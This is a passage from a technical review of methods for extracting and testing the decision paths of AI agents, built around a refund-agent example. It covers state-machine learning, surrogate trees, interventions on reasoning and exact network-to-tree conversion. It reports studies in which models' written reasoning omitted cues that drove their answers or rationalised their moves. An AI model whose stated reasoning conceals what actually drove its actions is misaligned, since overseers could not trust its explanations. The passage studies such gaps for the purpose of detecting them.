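| 8 | 1 | 0.96 | kept apart |
| 5 | 1 | 1.21 | merged |

With 50 runs of each kind, the map is correct and contains no unverified refund. With five of each, the limit is above 1, so no difference could be large enough to prevent the merge, and the map again includes the invented path. The same happens with 98 runs of one kind and two of the other.

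Alergia merges nodes unless it has evidence against doing so. That suits someone who wants a compact model of typical behaviour, but an auditor is often looking for a rare procedure, which is the kind Alergia is most likely to merge into a common one. A smaller α raises the limit and makes such merges more likely. With α = 0.005, the value Cho and colleagues use when they compare Alergia with their own method, Alergia needs 12 runs of each kind to keep the two lookups separate.

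With enough data, the method can recover a complicated machine. Mao and colleagues tested it on a simulated slot machine with 437 states. It found 436 states from 5,832 recorded games and all 437 from 23,246.

It did less well when the labels left out an important difference. In another version of the game, one reel had two kinds of "bar" symbol that affected the odds differently but looked the same in the record. The learned models didn't separate them. In one position where the true chance of three bars was 30%, their estimates were between 3% and 7%. A refund log has the same weakness if one label covers two situations that the agent treats differently.

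Alergia's test can also be improved. Merging two nodes forces their successors to merge as well, and Alergia tests each of these pairs separately. *FlexFringe* (2022), which describes a program for learning such machines, explains that this can block merges that should go ahead and leave the machine larger than necessary. It offers a single test of the whole merge as an alternative. Users can also add their own rules. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), which describes an extension to a widely used software library, combines Alergia's test with a condition based on knowledge of the system. A shop could use such a condition to forbid merging any node where the customer is verified with one where they aren't, however few runs the shop has.

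Alergia needed up to six times as many states as the machines of Cho and colleagues to reach about the same replay fitness. On the web-browsing dataset WebArena, it used 149 states, compared with 25. Cho and colleagues consider the smaller machines better, which is reasonable for their purposes. Fewer states mean more examples of each, and their failure classifier did better with the small machines on eight of nine datasets. But some of Alergia's extra states may separate histories that lead to different choices, as with the two lookups. Those states are needed to read a path off the map, but keeping them does not raise replay fitness.

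### Letting a language model choose the labels

Fixed labelling rules work well for an agent with a few named tools, but less well for one that types free-form commands and gets back pages of text. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the Atlas display for research agents described earlier, uses a language model to label the steps instead. The model reads the logs and proposes categories for the actions and for what the agent learned from them. It then merges categories that mean the same thing and assigns a pair of categories to every step. Alergia turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each arrow.

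The researchers tested this on an agent that looks for security weaknesses in 12 deliberately vulnerable practice computers. They recorded 20 runs on each computer and combined them into one chain for that computer. One chain shows that after the agent made the key discovery, it finished the task at once 30% of the time and otherwise went on exploring, which is hard to see from any single log. The chain doesn't explain the detours, and the researchers say they don't know why the agent made one of the unnecessary checks.

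Twenty runs is also a small number for Alergia. Each run passes through a node of the prefix tree at most once, so no node can have more than 20 continuations. With α = 0.05, even two nodes that all 20 runs passed through would have to differ by at least 61 percentage points for Alergia not to merge them. The chains can therefore miss moderate differences between histories.

Even so, one of the chains had 57 states, too many to take in at a glance. To explain how the agent succeeded, the researchers kept only the states on the shortest paths to success and removed the loops, which left seven states. The reduced chain shows a period of exploration followed by one crucial step, but it no longer shows how often the agent took the same early steps and failed.

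For tasks with a lot of exploration, they instead keep only the most probable arrows out of each state, remove the states that can no longer lead to success, and merge every group of states that can all reach one another into a single state. This cut another chain from 41 states to seven, but one of the merged groups contained a step that mattered for success. For example, an agent handling refunds might alternate between asking the customer questions and looking up orders. Merging that loop into "gather information" would hide the one lookup that found the delivery date.

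The chains turned out to be useful to other models. Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues gave advice based on them to two much smaller language models, which attempted each practice computer five times, or 60 attempts in all:

| Advice | Successes, 8-billion-parameter model | Successes, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| The most common successful steps | 1 | 7 |
| A detailed written guide | 5 | 13 |
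| One suggestion at a time, based on the current state | 17 | 23 |

The last method tracks where the small model is in the chain and suggests only the next step, because the researchers had noticed that small models lose their place in longer instructions. These results show that the chains contain information about how to do the tasks. They don't show that the chains describe how the original model chose its actions, since instructions can help a small model without describing that. The comparison also didn't include small models given an ordinary log of a successful run, so it isn't clear how much the chain itself adds. The team is planning user studies to test whether people find the chains easy to understand.

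### Describing the situation instead of the last step

The invented refund arose because the state "lookup" contained no information about the customer. A policy graph avoids this because its states describe the situation, such as "identity confirmed, order unknown". Each arrow gives the probability that the agent takes a particular action in one situation and ends up in another. The two lookups in the refund logs start from different situations, so the graph keeps them separate even if there are only a few runs.

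This works only if someone thinks to include the condition "identity confirmed" in the descriptions. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) discusses earlier work in which people write the conditions, and other work in which a decision tree finds them automatically. Finding conditions automatically saves labour, but the results can be harder to interpret because a cut-off between "high" and "low" may be arbitrary.

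You can use an ordinary policy graph to answer questions about single steps, such as "When does the agent pay a refund?" Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues extend it to longer-term goals. A user proposes a goal the agent might have, such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and uses the graph to calculate a number for how strongly the agent appears to intend it in each situation. The researchers accept that attributing intentions this way may not be strictly correct, but defend it as useful in practice.

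*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu et al., 2026) proposes a way to catch invented paths automatically. The system records variables at each tool call, such as whether the tests have passed or how many files the agent has changed. A decision tree then finds the conditions that best predict the next tool, and each leaf of the tree becomes a state. A program uses the resulting map to calculate the highest chance of success and the lowest chance of failure across all the ways the agent might choose its tools.

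The system also keeps a prefix tree of the logged runs. If it finds a worrying path on the map, it can check the tree to see whether any run followed that path. For the path "lookup, refund" it would find none, so it would split the "lookup" state, perhaps by whether the identity is confirmed. So far the prototype builds the map and calculates the probabilities, but Koohestani and colleagues leave the automatic splitting for future work. They demonstrate the rest on a simple agent that reads and writes files.

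AgentTrails links the steps of a run by the data they share, and it can also combine runs. Wu and colleagues line up the tools, files and dependencies that recur in several runs and join them into one graph. The arrows in this graph show which results the agent reused, rather than which step came next.

### Does the map describe the model or the system around it?

Cho and colleagues suggest that a map built from one model's logs may remain accurate when the shop switches to another model. They pooled the τ²-Bench runs of four language models and built one machine from them, which replayed every model's new runs perfectly. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the structure of the runs more than the model does.

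But pooling makes this result almost inevitable, because the pooled machine has every arrow that any of the four models produced, apart from a few that occurred only once. Suppose one refund model always follows "verify, lookup, refund" and another always follows "lookup, deny". They have no arrows in common, yet a machine built from both sets of runs has a fitness of 1 on each set.

Machines built separately for each model are better evidence. In the refund example, the first model's machine would score 0 on the second model's runs. When Cho and colleagues replayed one model's runs on another's machine, the average fitness was 0.96 for airline tasks, 0.97 for retail and 0.99 for telecom. The separate machines shared 80% to 92% of their transitions. The four models seem to move through these tasks in similar ways.

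Part of that similarity comes from the format of the logs, because a tool's reply follows a tool call whichever model made the call. The comparison also ignores how often each model follows each arrow, so two models could have identical machines even if one denied 10% of requests and the other 40%. Because of such differences, a failure classifier scored 0.88 on average when trained and tested on the same model, but only 0.79 when tested on a different one.

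To compare the influence of the model with that of the surrounding code, a study has to vary both. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) includes runs of one model, Claude 3.5, in two coding systems. In SWE-agent, where the model decides what to do next, it took 33 steps on average and had a repertoire of 42 recurring procedures. In Agentless, which follows a programmed sequence, it took 13 steps on average and had a repertoire of one. When the code prescribes the order of the steps, a map of the runs mostly reflects the code rather than the model's decisions.

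Different models in the same system can still be told apart by their runs. Oderinwale trained a classifier to recognise which agent had produced a run, and it was right 86% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Most of the agents were different models running in SWE-agent. Claude 4 was one of the easiest to recognise, since 60% of its transitions went from reading one file to reading another. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were easy to confuse. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) also finds that coding models with the same success rate can reach their solutions by different routes.

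These habits also depend on the surrounding code. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) identified 14 models from how they browsed websites, with scores of up to 96% for the most recognisable model. But the classifier did little better than chance when it was trained on one browsing system and tested on another. It also relied mainly on the timing of actions, which a decision path normally leaves out, so the models' paths may be less distinctive than these scores suggest. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) builds its behavioural profiles of coding models separately for each system.

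The studies suggest that the surrounding system largely determines which steps can follow which, while the model has more influence on how often each step follows another. A map would be easier to interpret if it showed whether the system or the model was responsible for each arrow. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) proposes such labels for individual runs. They record whether the model took a step unprompted, the model took it after a message from the surrounding code, or the code took it for the model. In the study's comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, almost all the responses to signs of failure came from the model unprompted. On the shop's map, the same labels would distinguish an identity check that the code enforces from one that the model only tends to make. Only the second could disappear when the shop changes models.

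## How can a decision path be tested for faithfulness?

The easiest test is to check whether a decision path matches the agent's recorded behavior. But a map that replays every logged run, or a distilled tree that matches every recorded choice, can still be wrong about why the agent acted. A stronger test is to change something and run the agent again, and the strictest is to prove that the path holds in every situation it covers.

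### What agreement leaves out

Agreement is the share of tested situations in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action, so it depends on which situations are tested. Suppose the shop tests the 30-day tree against the network that responds only to message length, using 1,000 of that network's logged cases. In 600 cases the order was recent and the message short, and in 400 the order was older and the message long. The tree and the network agree on all 1,000, and they would keep agreeing on new cases as long as recent orders came with short messages and older orders with long ones.

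The shop then copies each case and changes only the order date, moving recent orders past the limit and older ones inside it. The network's choices stay the same because the messages haven't changed, but the tree reverses all of its choices.

| Test set | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 logged cases | 100% |
| The 1,000 copies with changed dates | 0% |
| Both sets together | 50% |

Agreement can also be high because the agent rarely varies its actions. If the agent pays 95% of requests, the rule "always pay" agrees with it 95% of the time but explains none of the refusals. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), one agent for the game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout its recorded games. Every surrogate therefore matched it, and the paper treats that comparison as uninformative.

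### High agreement, poor play

Agreement, like DAgger, gives every wrong action the same weight. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted trees and regression formulas to networks that play Atari games. One formula for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with its network on 82.9% of states but played badly. A tree for Road Runner agreed with its network on only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than the network. Road Runner has 18 actions, and several probably have much the same effect at a given moment, so a surrogate can often choose a different action without losing points.

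ReShap contains a similar case from Lunar Lander, where two surrogates imitated one of the study's weaker agents:

| Surrogate | Agreement with the agent | Share of the agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense if the goal is to replace the agent with something simpler. But if the goal is to explain the agent, a surrogate that earns twice the agent's reward must be doing something the agent doesn't do, which is a reason to doubt it as an explanation.

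Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict numbers instead of choosing actions. The equivalent of agreement is then a measure of fit:

fit = 1 − (average squared difference between surrogate and network) / (variance of the network's predictions)

A fit of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the network's average prediction. For a network that predicted medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate had a fit of 0.92. But when scored in the same way against the real costs, the surrogate got only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network. A linear model trained directly on the costs got 0.78. The surrogate had reproduced the network's errors and missed much of what made the network more accurate than a linear model.

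Fit also didn't predict when a surrogate would do well on new data. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fit was about 0.65 in that range and about the same for the richest 10%. Its price predictions were clearly worse than the network's in the middle range but slightly better for the richest group, because the network did badly there. A high fit score therefore means that the surrogate's outputs resemble the network's, not that the surrogate contains whatever makes the network accurate.

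### Changing one thing at a time

The same kind of edit works on a single case. An older order date in Dana's case changes the tree's choice but not the network's, and a longer message does the reverse. The shop can run this test even if another company owns the language model, by replaying the run up to the lookup, replacing the result and letting the agent continue. A language model's choices are often partly random, so the shop has to repeat each version several times and compare how often the agent pays.

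The edited case also has to make sense. If Dana's message says the kettle came last week and the edited lookup says it came 45 days ago, the agent may react to the contradiction rather than the date. And the shop can only edit features it can interpret. Qian and Zhao's trees test 16 numbers that a network computes from the screen, so one of their paths begins with "feature 12 is at most 14,173". Nobody knows what in the game would have to change to alter that number alone, which Qian and Zhao list as a limitation.

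Changing one feature at a time can miss a cause when either of two causes is enough to produce the decision. Suppose another network pays if the message is short or the order is recent, and Dana's case meets both conditions. If the shop changes only the message or only the date, the network still pays because the other condition holds. Each feature therefore looks irrelevant, even though the network refuses if the shop changes both.

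### Checking an explanation claim by claim

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built interventions into a system that writes explanations of a trained policy. Their method, FAX, treats a draft explanation as a set of guesses:

1. A language model collects evidence from standard explanation tools and writes a draft.
2. It splits the draft into separate claims, for example that a game-playing agent made a stone pickaxe because it was after iron, and notes the evidence for each.
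3. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests. A good test is an edit to the game state for which the claim predicts a particular result.
4. The original policy runs on the edited state. If someone removes the iron and the policy still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails.
5. The language model writes the final explanation. It keeps the claims that passed, removes or rewrites those that failed, and leaves out or hedges those that the tests couldn't settle.

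FAX was tested on Crafter, a game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Three policies had learned from different rewards. One reward favoured diamonds, one favoured a large inventory, and one deducted points for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question, such as why the policy made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

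To score an explanation, another language model reads it and writes five predictions of what the policy would do in edited states. The policy then runs on those states, and the score is the share of predictions that are correct. General knowledge of Crafter helps the predicting model less than in most tests, because the three policies can behave differently in the same state.

| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness score | Fluency |
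|---|---|---|
| Output of several explanation tools, shown directly | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no checking | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Same, but told to reflect on its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language models' explanations were all almost equally fluent, so a reader couldn't have used fluency to pick out the better ones. Asking the model to reconsider its draft (reflection) didn't help. Reflection was scored in a separate round, in which FAX got 0.40. Both methods started from identical drafts in that round, and FAX did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios, so the improvement came from the tests and not from the rewriting.

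The score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were true. Each explanation is tested on predictions based on its own claims, so one that describes a few simple reactions may get easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. This may favor FAX, which has already run the policy on some edited states and can report what happened. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They also note that they didn't test a method with the same number of extra policy queries but no claim-checking, and that no people took part. Checking also increases token use, to about 38,700 tokens (fragments of text) per question from 14,900 without it.

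On three familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the same kind of score was much less informative. A language model that had never queried the classifier scored 0.74, while FAX scored 0.70 and random guessing gives about 0.5. The model could use the general link between high blood glucose and diabetes to predict the classifier's behaviour without any information about that particular classifier. An explanation of the refund agent could score well in the same way, because anyone who knows the shop's 30-day rule can guess most of the agent's decisions.

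Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between how certain a piece of evidence is and how much it covers. "The agent still pays when only the date is changed to 45 days" is certain because somebody ran the agent and saw the result, but it covers only one customer and one edit. "The agent gives little weight to dates" would cover thousands of cases, but it relies on statistics that can mislead. FAX uses the broad tools to suggest claims and the narrow ones to test them. A claim that passes is known to hold only for the states tested.

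### Proving that a path holds

A proof removes that limit by covering every state of a given kind. The strictest standard for a whole surrogate is exact equivalence, meaning that the surrogate and the network choose the same action for every permitted input. A program can search for an input on which the two disagree. For the refund tree, it would soon find a recent order with a long message, a combination no customer had ever sent. If the program proves that the two never disagree, the surrogate correctly predicts the result of every possible edit.

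Exact equivalence between a tree and the network doesn't show that the network performs the tree's checks in order. Two trees can give the same answer to every request even if one checks identity before the order date and the other checks the order date first.

A proof may be practical to compute for a small network but not for a large one. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) note that many problems of verifying and explaining trained models are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large instance quickly. They also note that the best programs for one common class of these problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware.

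A proof about one run is often enough. *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* (Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, 2023) defines a provable reason for a sequence of decisions. A list of facts about the starting state explains a sequence of actions if the policy would take exactly those actions from every starting state in which the facts hold. The list is minimal if dropping any fact from it breaks this guarantee.

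Their example is Yvette, who has to cross a toll road to reach her holiday. It is a sunny Friday, and she is at home with no cash and no pass. Her policy is:

- If she has a pass or cash, or is already past the toll gate, drive towards the destination.
- Otherwise, if she isn't at the cash machine, drive there.
- Otherwise, if it is sunny, withdraw cash.
- Otherwise, buy a pass online.

The algorithm starts with every fact about the situation and tries to remove them one by one. Every step is the same whatever day it is, so "Friday" can be removed. Without "sunny", the policy still sends Yvette to the cash machine, but if it were raining, she would then buy a pass instead of withdrawing cash, so "sunny" has to stay. An explanation of the first action alone would have left out the weather. A reader who sees it in the full explanation may well ask why a travel policy depends on the weather.

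Selvey and colleagues prove that such a list can be checked one step at a time, which avoids combining a copy of the network for every step into a single problem that soon becomes too hard to solve. If z₁ is the original list and zᵢ₊₁ is what is still known after action aᵢ, then z₁ explains the whole sequence if and only if each zᵢ on its own guarantees aᵢ. With n steps and m facts, the algorithm needs at most about n × m checks. It can often stop early, because once an action sets a fact to a new value, later steps no longer depend on the old one.

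This approach also handles the network that issues a refund if the message is short or the order is recent. At the last step of Dana's run, "short message" and "recent order" each guarantee a refund, so each is a complete reason. The algorithm returns one of them, depending on which fact it tries to remove first. For the network that responds only to the message, the algorithm would always keep the message and drop the date.

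Selvey and colleagues tested the method on small networks that had learned four planning tasks. In the task with the longest runs, a robot carries balls between two rooms. The method explained 14 of the 15 problems within a four-hour limit, including one with a run of 41 actions, which took 1,442 checks. Most of these explanations used about a quarter of the facts in the input. The direct method could only explain problems with up to four balls.

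For this method to work, the networks had to be sparse, with most of their connections removed during training, because the standard versions were too large for the solver. The method also needs an exact description of what every action does, with no randomness and no effects that depend on circumstances. A language-model agent at a refund desk meets hardly any of these conditions, so the available evidence about such agents comes from running them again.

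### Testing what the agent writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can differ from the actual decision path. It may leave out something that influenced the action, or it may not have influenced the action at all.

Testers can look for omissions in a model's reasoning by giving it the same task with and without a hint that shouldn't matter. If the hint changes the answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which the written reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where the model had used it. That figure may not apply to agents that use tools. According to *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), most research on faithful reasoning has studied language models outside agent settings.

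Testing whether the text influences the action requires changing the text. One option is to have the model rewrite everything from a chosen sentence onward many times and measure how the outcomes change. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses this kind of resampling to find the sentences that matter most. Suppose the refund agent pays in 95% of reruns that keep the sentence "the order is within 30 days", and in 60% of those where it writes something else instead. The sentence, or something that follows from it, then makes a difference of 35 percentage points.

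A more drastic option is to swap in reasoning from another case. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) does this with agents that manage files by typing commands. The agent reads a history that says whether a log file is locked, and then decides whether to move it. Each history has a twin in which the lock is the other way round. The table shows how many times each model moved the file:

| File and reasoning | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
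|---|---|---|
| Unlocked, no reasoning | 18 | 31 |
| Locked, no reasoning | 4 | 9 |
| Unlocked, its own reasoning | 45 | 41 |
| Locked, its own reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Locked, reasoning from the unlocked twin | 43 | 41 |

With the swapped reasoning, the agents moved locked files about as often as they normally moved unlocked ones, even though the history still showed the files as locked. The history had some effect on the command's probability, but the reasoning had more. For these two fairly small models, the written reasoning was clearly one cause of the action.

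*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that move around a grid. Editing the reasoning strongly changed which actions the agents preferred. But those preferences settled well before the reasoning ended, so the last sentences of an explanation may come after the choice is practically fixed. A decision path that quotes only the conclusion could therefore be quoting text that had little effect on the choice.

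These results are compatible with the finding about hints. In the refund example, a short message might lead the model to write "the order is within 30 days, so a refund is due", and that sentence might then lead to the payment. If the shop edits the sentence, the action changes, so the sentence is a real cause. But the message caused the sentence, and the reasoning leaves that out. The shop can detect this omission by rewording the message, but not by swapping the reasoning.

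The text doesn't always have this much influence. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models fill in a checklist or a similar structure before giving a decision. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the checklist into the answer, such as adding up the points for a chemistry exam, so exactly one answer follows from the checklist, even after it is edited. They counted how often a model's answer matched its own checklist, and how often it matched both before and after the edit.

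On three of the four tasks, consistency fell by an average of about 18 to 23 percentage points when the models also had to follow the edited version. In fact-checking, the models were consistent with their own checklists about 72% of the time, but with both the original and edited checklists only about 49% of the time. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, did worst on predicting the output of a short program. It was consistent with its own step-by-step trace in 74% of cases, but with both the original and edited traces in only 16%. Somov and colleagues suggest that strong models can work out the output directly from the program and so don't need the trace. In exam grading, where the models needed the checklist to get the score, the strongest models' consistency fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points.

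These were single decisions, not agent runs, and the researchers had turned off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode. The problem largely disappeared when the models instead passed the checklist to an outside tool that calculated the answer.

A model that ignores an edited checklist may be sensibly trusting the facts in front of it, which the edit often contradicts, rather than hiding its reasons. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) treats such resistance as an improvement. It tested a model on 400 choices from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, giving it a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action each time. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time, compared with 28.25% after training that taught it to judge actions. A shop would want this resistance in a refund agent, but it makes the test harder to interpret. An agent that rejects bad arguments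 may still rely on its own reasoning, and replacing that reasoning with an argument it rejects can't show whether it does.

Another test is whether the written steps are enough to reach the answer. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) gives only the steps to a separate program, which carries them out without seeing the original problem. The program recovered about 95% of the answers that the model had got right on a set of competition mathematics problems, and about 39% on questions that require facts from several sources. Steps that fail this test are incomplete as instructions. Passing shows that the steps lead to the answer, but the model could have reached it another way. For example, the rule "check the date and pay if it is within 30 days" would pass in Dana's case regardless of what the network responded to.

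Researchers can also compare an agent's stated reasons with its actions over many steps, without intervening. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play poker against each other and against simple programs. Before each move, the model wrote down its reasoning. Fixed rules and a language-model judge then compared the reasoning with the move and with figures such as the odds of winning. They marked the reasoning "rationalised" if it contradicted the move or the figures, was implausible, or left out something important to the decision.

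| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the judge | Rationalised, according to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |

The judge marked 77% of the explanations for high-risk moves as rationalised, compared with 38% of those for other moves. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions get more complex. But they also found that the judges were less reliable once shared cards were on the table, which may explain part of the increase.

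The comparison measures consistency, which is weaker evidence of faithfulness than an intervention provides. If a player miscalculates its odds and bets because of the mistake, its reasoning would look like a rationalisation even though that reasoning caused the bet. A player that reasoned soundly but acted for some other reason would still pass the test.

One part of the study did test what caused the models' moves. The models kept numerical profiles of their opponents, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness, which they could use when choosing a move. Wang and colleagues changed one score sharply, for example from 0.5 to about 0.92, kept everything else the same and reran the decision. They repeated each condition 50 times per model and compared the results with reruns of the unedited decision, to separate the effect from chance. The move changed in about a quarter of cases, and nearly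 nine in ten of the shifts were in the direction the new score implied. The profiles therefore influenced some of the moves. In the remaining cases, they may have played no part, or the best move may have been so clear that a different profile would not have changed it.

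## Do extracted paths match what the neural network computes?

Rerunning an agent with an edited message or lookup result shows whether the edit changes the agent's choice, but not how the network computes that choice. Researchers with access to the network's internal values can look for the steps of that computation directly. For some simple networks, they can write out a decision tree that performs the same calculation. For larger networks, they have to settle for a coarser path and then show that the network uses it.

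### A network that is exactly a tree

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs.

Suppose a tiny refund network receives only two numbers, the days since the order arrived (d) and the number of words in the customer's message (w). It has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and pays if its score is above 0:

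h₁ = max(0, 90 − d − w)

h₂ = max(0, d − 30)

score = h₁ − 2h₂ − 10

Two units allow at most four patterns, each with its own rule:

| h₁ | h₂ | Requests with this pattern | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | d + w < 90 and d ≤ 30 | 80 − d − w | refund if d + w < 80 |
| on | on | d + w < 90 and d > 30 | 140 − 3d − w | refund if 3d + w < 140 |
| off | off | d + w ≥ 90 and d ≤ 30 | −10 | deny |
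| off | on | d + w ≥ 90 and d > 30 | 50 − 2d | deny |

If Dana writes 20 words about a kettle that arrived 12 days ago, her path is:

d + w < 90 → d ≤ 30 → score = 80 − 12 − 20 = 48 → refund

This tree gives the network's answer for every possible request, including kinds that no customer has sent. A 12-day-old order with a 75-word message gets a denial, and a 35-day-old order with a 20-word message gets a refund. A distilled tree could get both wrong if every recent order in the log came with a short message.

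*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every fully connected ReLU network with a single output unit has an equivalent oblique tree, with questions such as "d + w < 90". *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the conversion to networks for images and sequences, and to other units whose output is made of straight-line pieces. The resulting tree has one level for each unit. In deeper layers, the weights in a question depend on which earlier units are on, so questions at the same level differ between branches.

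Each question on such a path corresponds to something the network calculates, which isn't guaranteed for a path that only matches the network's outputs. But the order of the questions about h₁ and h₂ is arbitrary, because the network computes both at the same time. The question about h₂ is also redundant when h₁ is off, because the network then denies the refund regardless of h₂.

### Why nobody can read the exact path

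A network with n ReLU units has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns, which is 1,024 for 10 units, about a million for 20, and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) exploit this growth by training networks in which M units represent an oblique decision tree with 2^M leaves.

Many patterns can't occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 64 units, each unit splits the plane of possible requests along a line, and 64 lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions. But the limit rises steeply with the number of inputs, and a game screen has thousands of inputs.

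Running the network once and noting which units are on gives the exact path for a single decision, without building the whole tree. But a network with 64 units produces a path of 64 questions, each with its own weight for every input. Few people could tell from such a path why the agent acted, even though anyone could check the arithmetic.

Monke and colleagues therefore convert their trees into importance scores for the features. On Dana's path, where the formula is 80 − d − w, one more day or word would lower the score by one, provided no unit switches. Widely used methods that estimate importance scores without the tree gave different results. In test cases with a known correct answer, only the scores from the tree matched it. However, the conversion replaces the path with a list of scores, and it could still have trouble scaling to image tasks.

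### Why attention is different

The equivalence depends on the network's weights staying fixed once training ends. Transformers also use attention, which calculates new weights from the text itself. For each position in the text, attention combines information from the positions it can read:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

vᵢ is the information from position i, and sᵢ is a score for that position's relevance. Both depend on the text. If the lookup result changes from 12 days to 45, the information from that position changes, and its score may change too. A new score changes every other weight, because the weights have to add up to 1.

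An attention layer multiplies one quantity that depends on the text by another, so its output doesn't follow a single linear formula even if every ReLU unit keeps its state. The proof by Monke and colleagues requires functions that treat each value separately and consist of a finite number of straight pieces, and the function that computes attention weights meets neither condition. Straight pieces could approximate its curves, but they warn that such approximations can create too many regions for a tree. The simple conversion therefore doesn't give an exact tree for the language model behind a refund agent.

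### Grouping a network's internal values

A coarser method can handle transformers, but it is not exact. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) records a network's internal values at several layers for thousands of images and sorts the values at each layer into a few groups. The path for a new image lists the number of the nearest group at each layer, such as 2 → 5 → 1. This path describes the network's layers during one decision, not the steps of an agent's run.

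They tested whether the paths would expose a shortcut that they had planted. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using images in which cats usually had a red patch and dogs a blue one. Almost all the test images followed one of three paths:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | almost all blue |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | almost all red |
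| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

Most of this table would also fit a network that recognised animals, because animal and patch colour nearly always coincide. Colour fits slightly better, since almost all 52 cats on the first path had blue patches. Stronger evidence came when the researchers randomised the patch colours and the network's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, close to guessing. The paths helped identify what to test, as a distilled tree can, but the researchers established that the network relied on colour by changing the patches.

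To measure faithfulness, Kroeger and Bindschaedler train a second model to predict the network's answer from the path alone, and report its agreement with the network. These are the results for a network that sorts photographs of people into five hair categories:

| Information given to the second model | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 groups | 71% |
| Earlier layers only | 78% |
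| Full path, 5 groups in the final layer | 81% |
| Full path, 10 groups in the final layer | 88% |
| Full path, 15 groups in the final layer | about 90% |

The network produces its answer in the final layer, so dividing that layer into more groups partly describes the answer in more detail. Doubling the number of groups in that layer also doubles the number of possible paths.

The paths can change without the answer changing. With moderate noise added to the images, 10% of the group assignments changed while accuracy was still 93%. Kroeger and Bindschaedler see this as an early warning that the network is becoming unreliable. The result also suggests that some of the distinctions in a path don't affect the answer.

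For a vision transformer, Kroeger and Bindschaedler grouped the values at four layers, which made 800,000 paths possible. The images followed 28,712 of these paths, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images. The researchers describe the paths as statistical correlations and don't claim that they identify causes. All their tests concern single decisions about images. Applying the method to an agent's run would require a path for every step and a choice of which words of the growing text to include.

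Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, come closer to a causal test. Their path is a small set of the network's neurons, and they check whether the network still gives the same answer with all the others switched off. If it does, those neurons are enough to produce the answer. But a separate network picks the neurons for each image based on the original network's internal values, so the selection itself might carry information about the answer. This work is also limited to image recognition.

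### Future moves inside a Sokoban network

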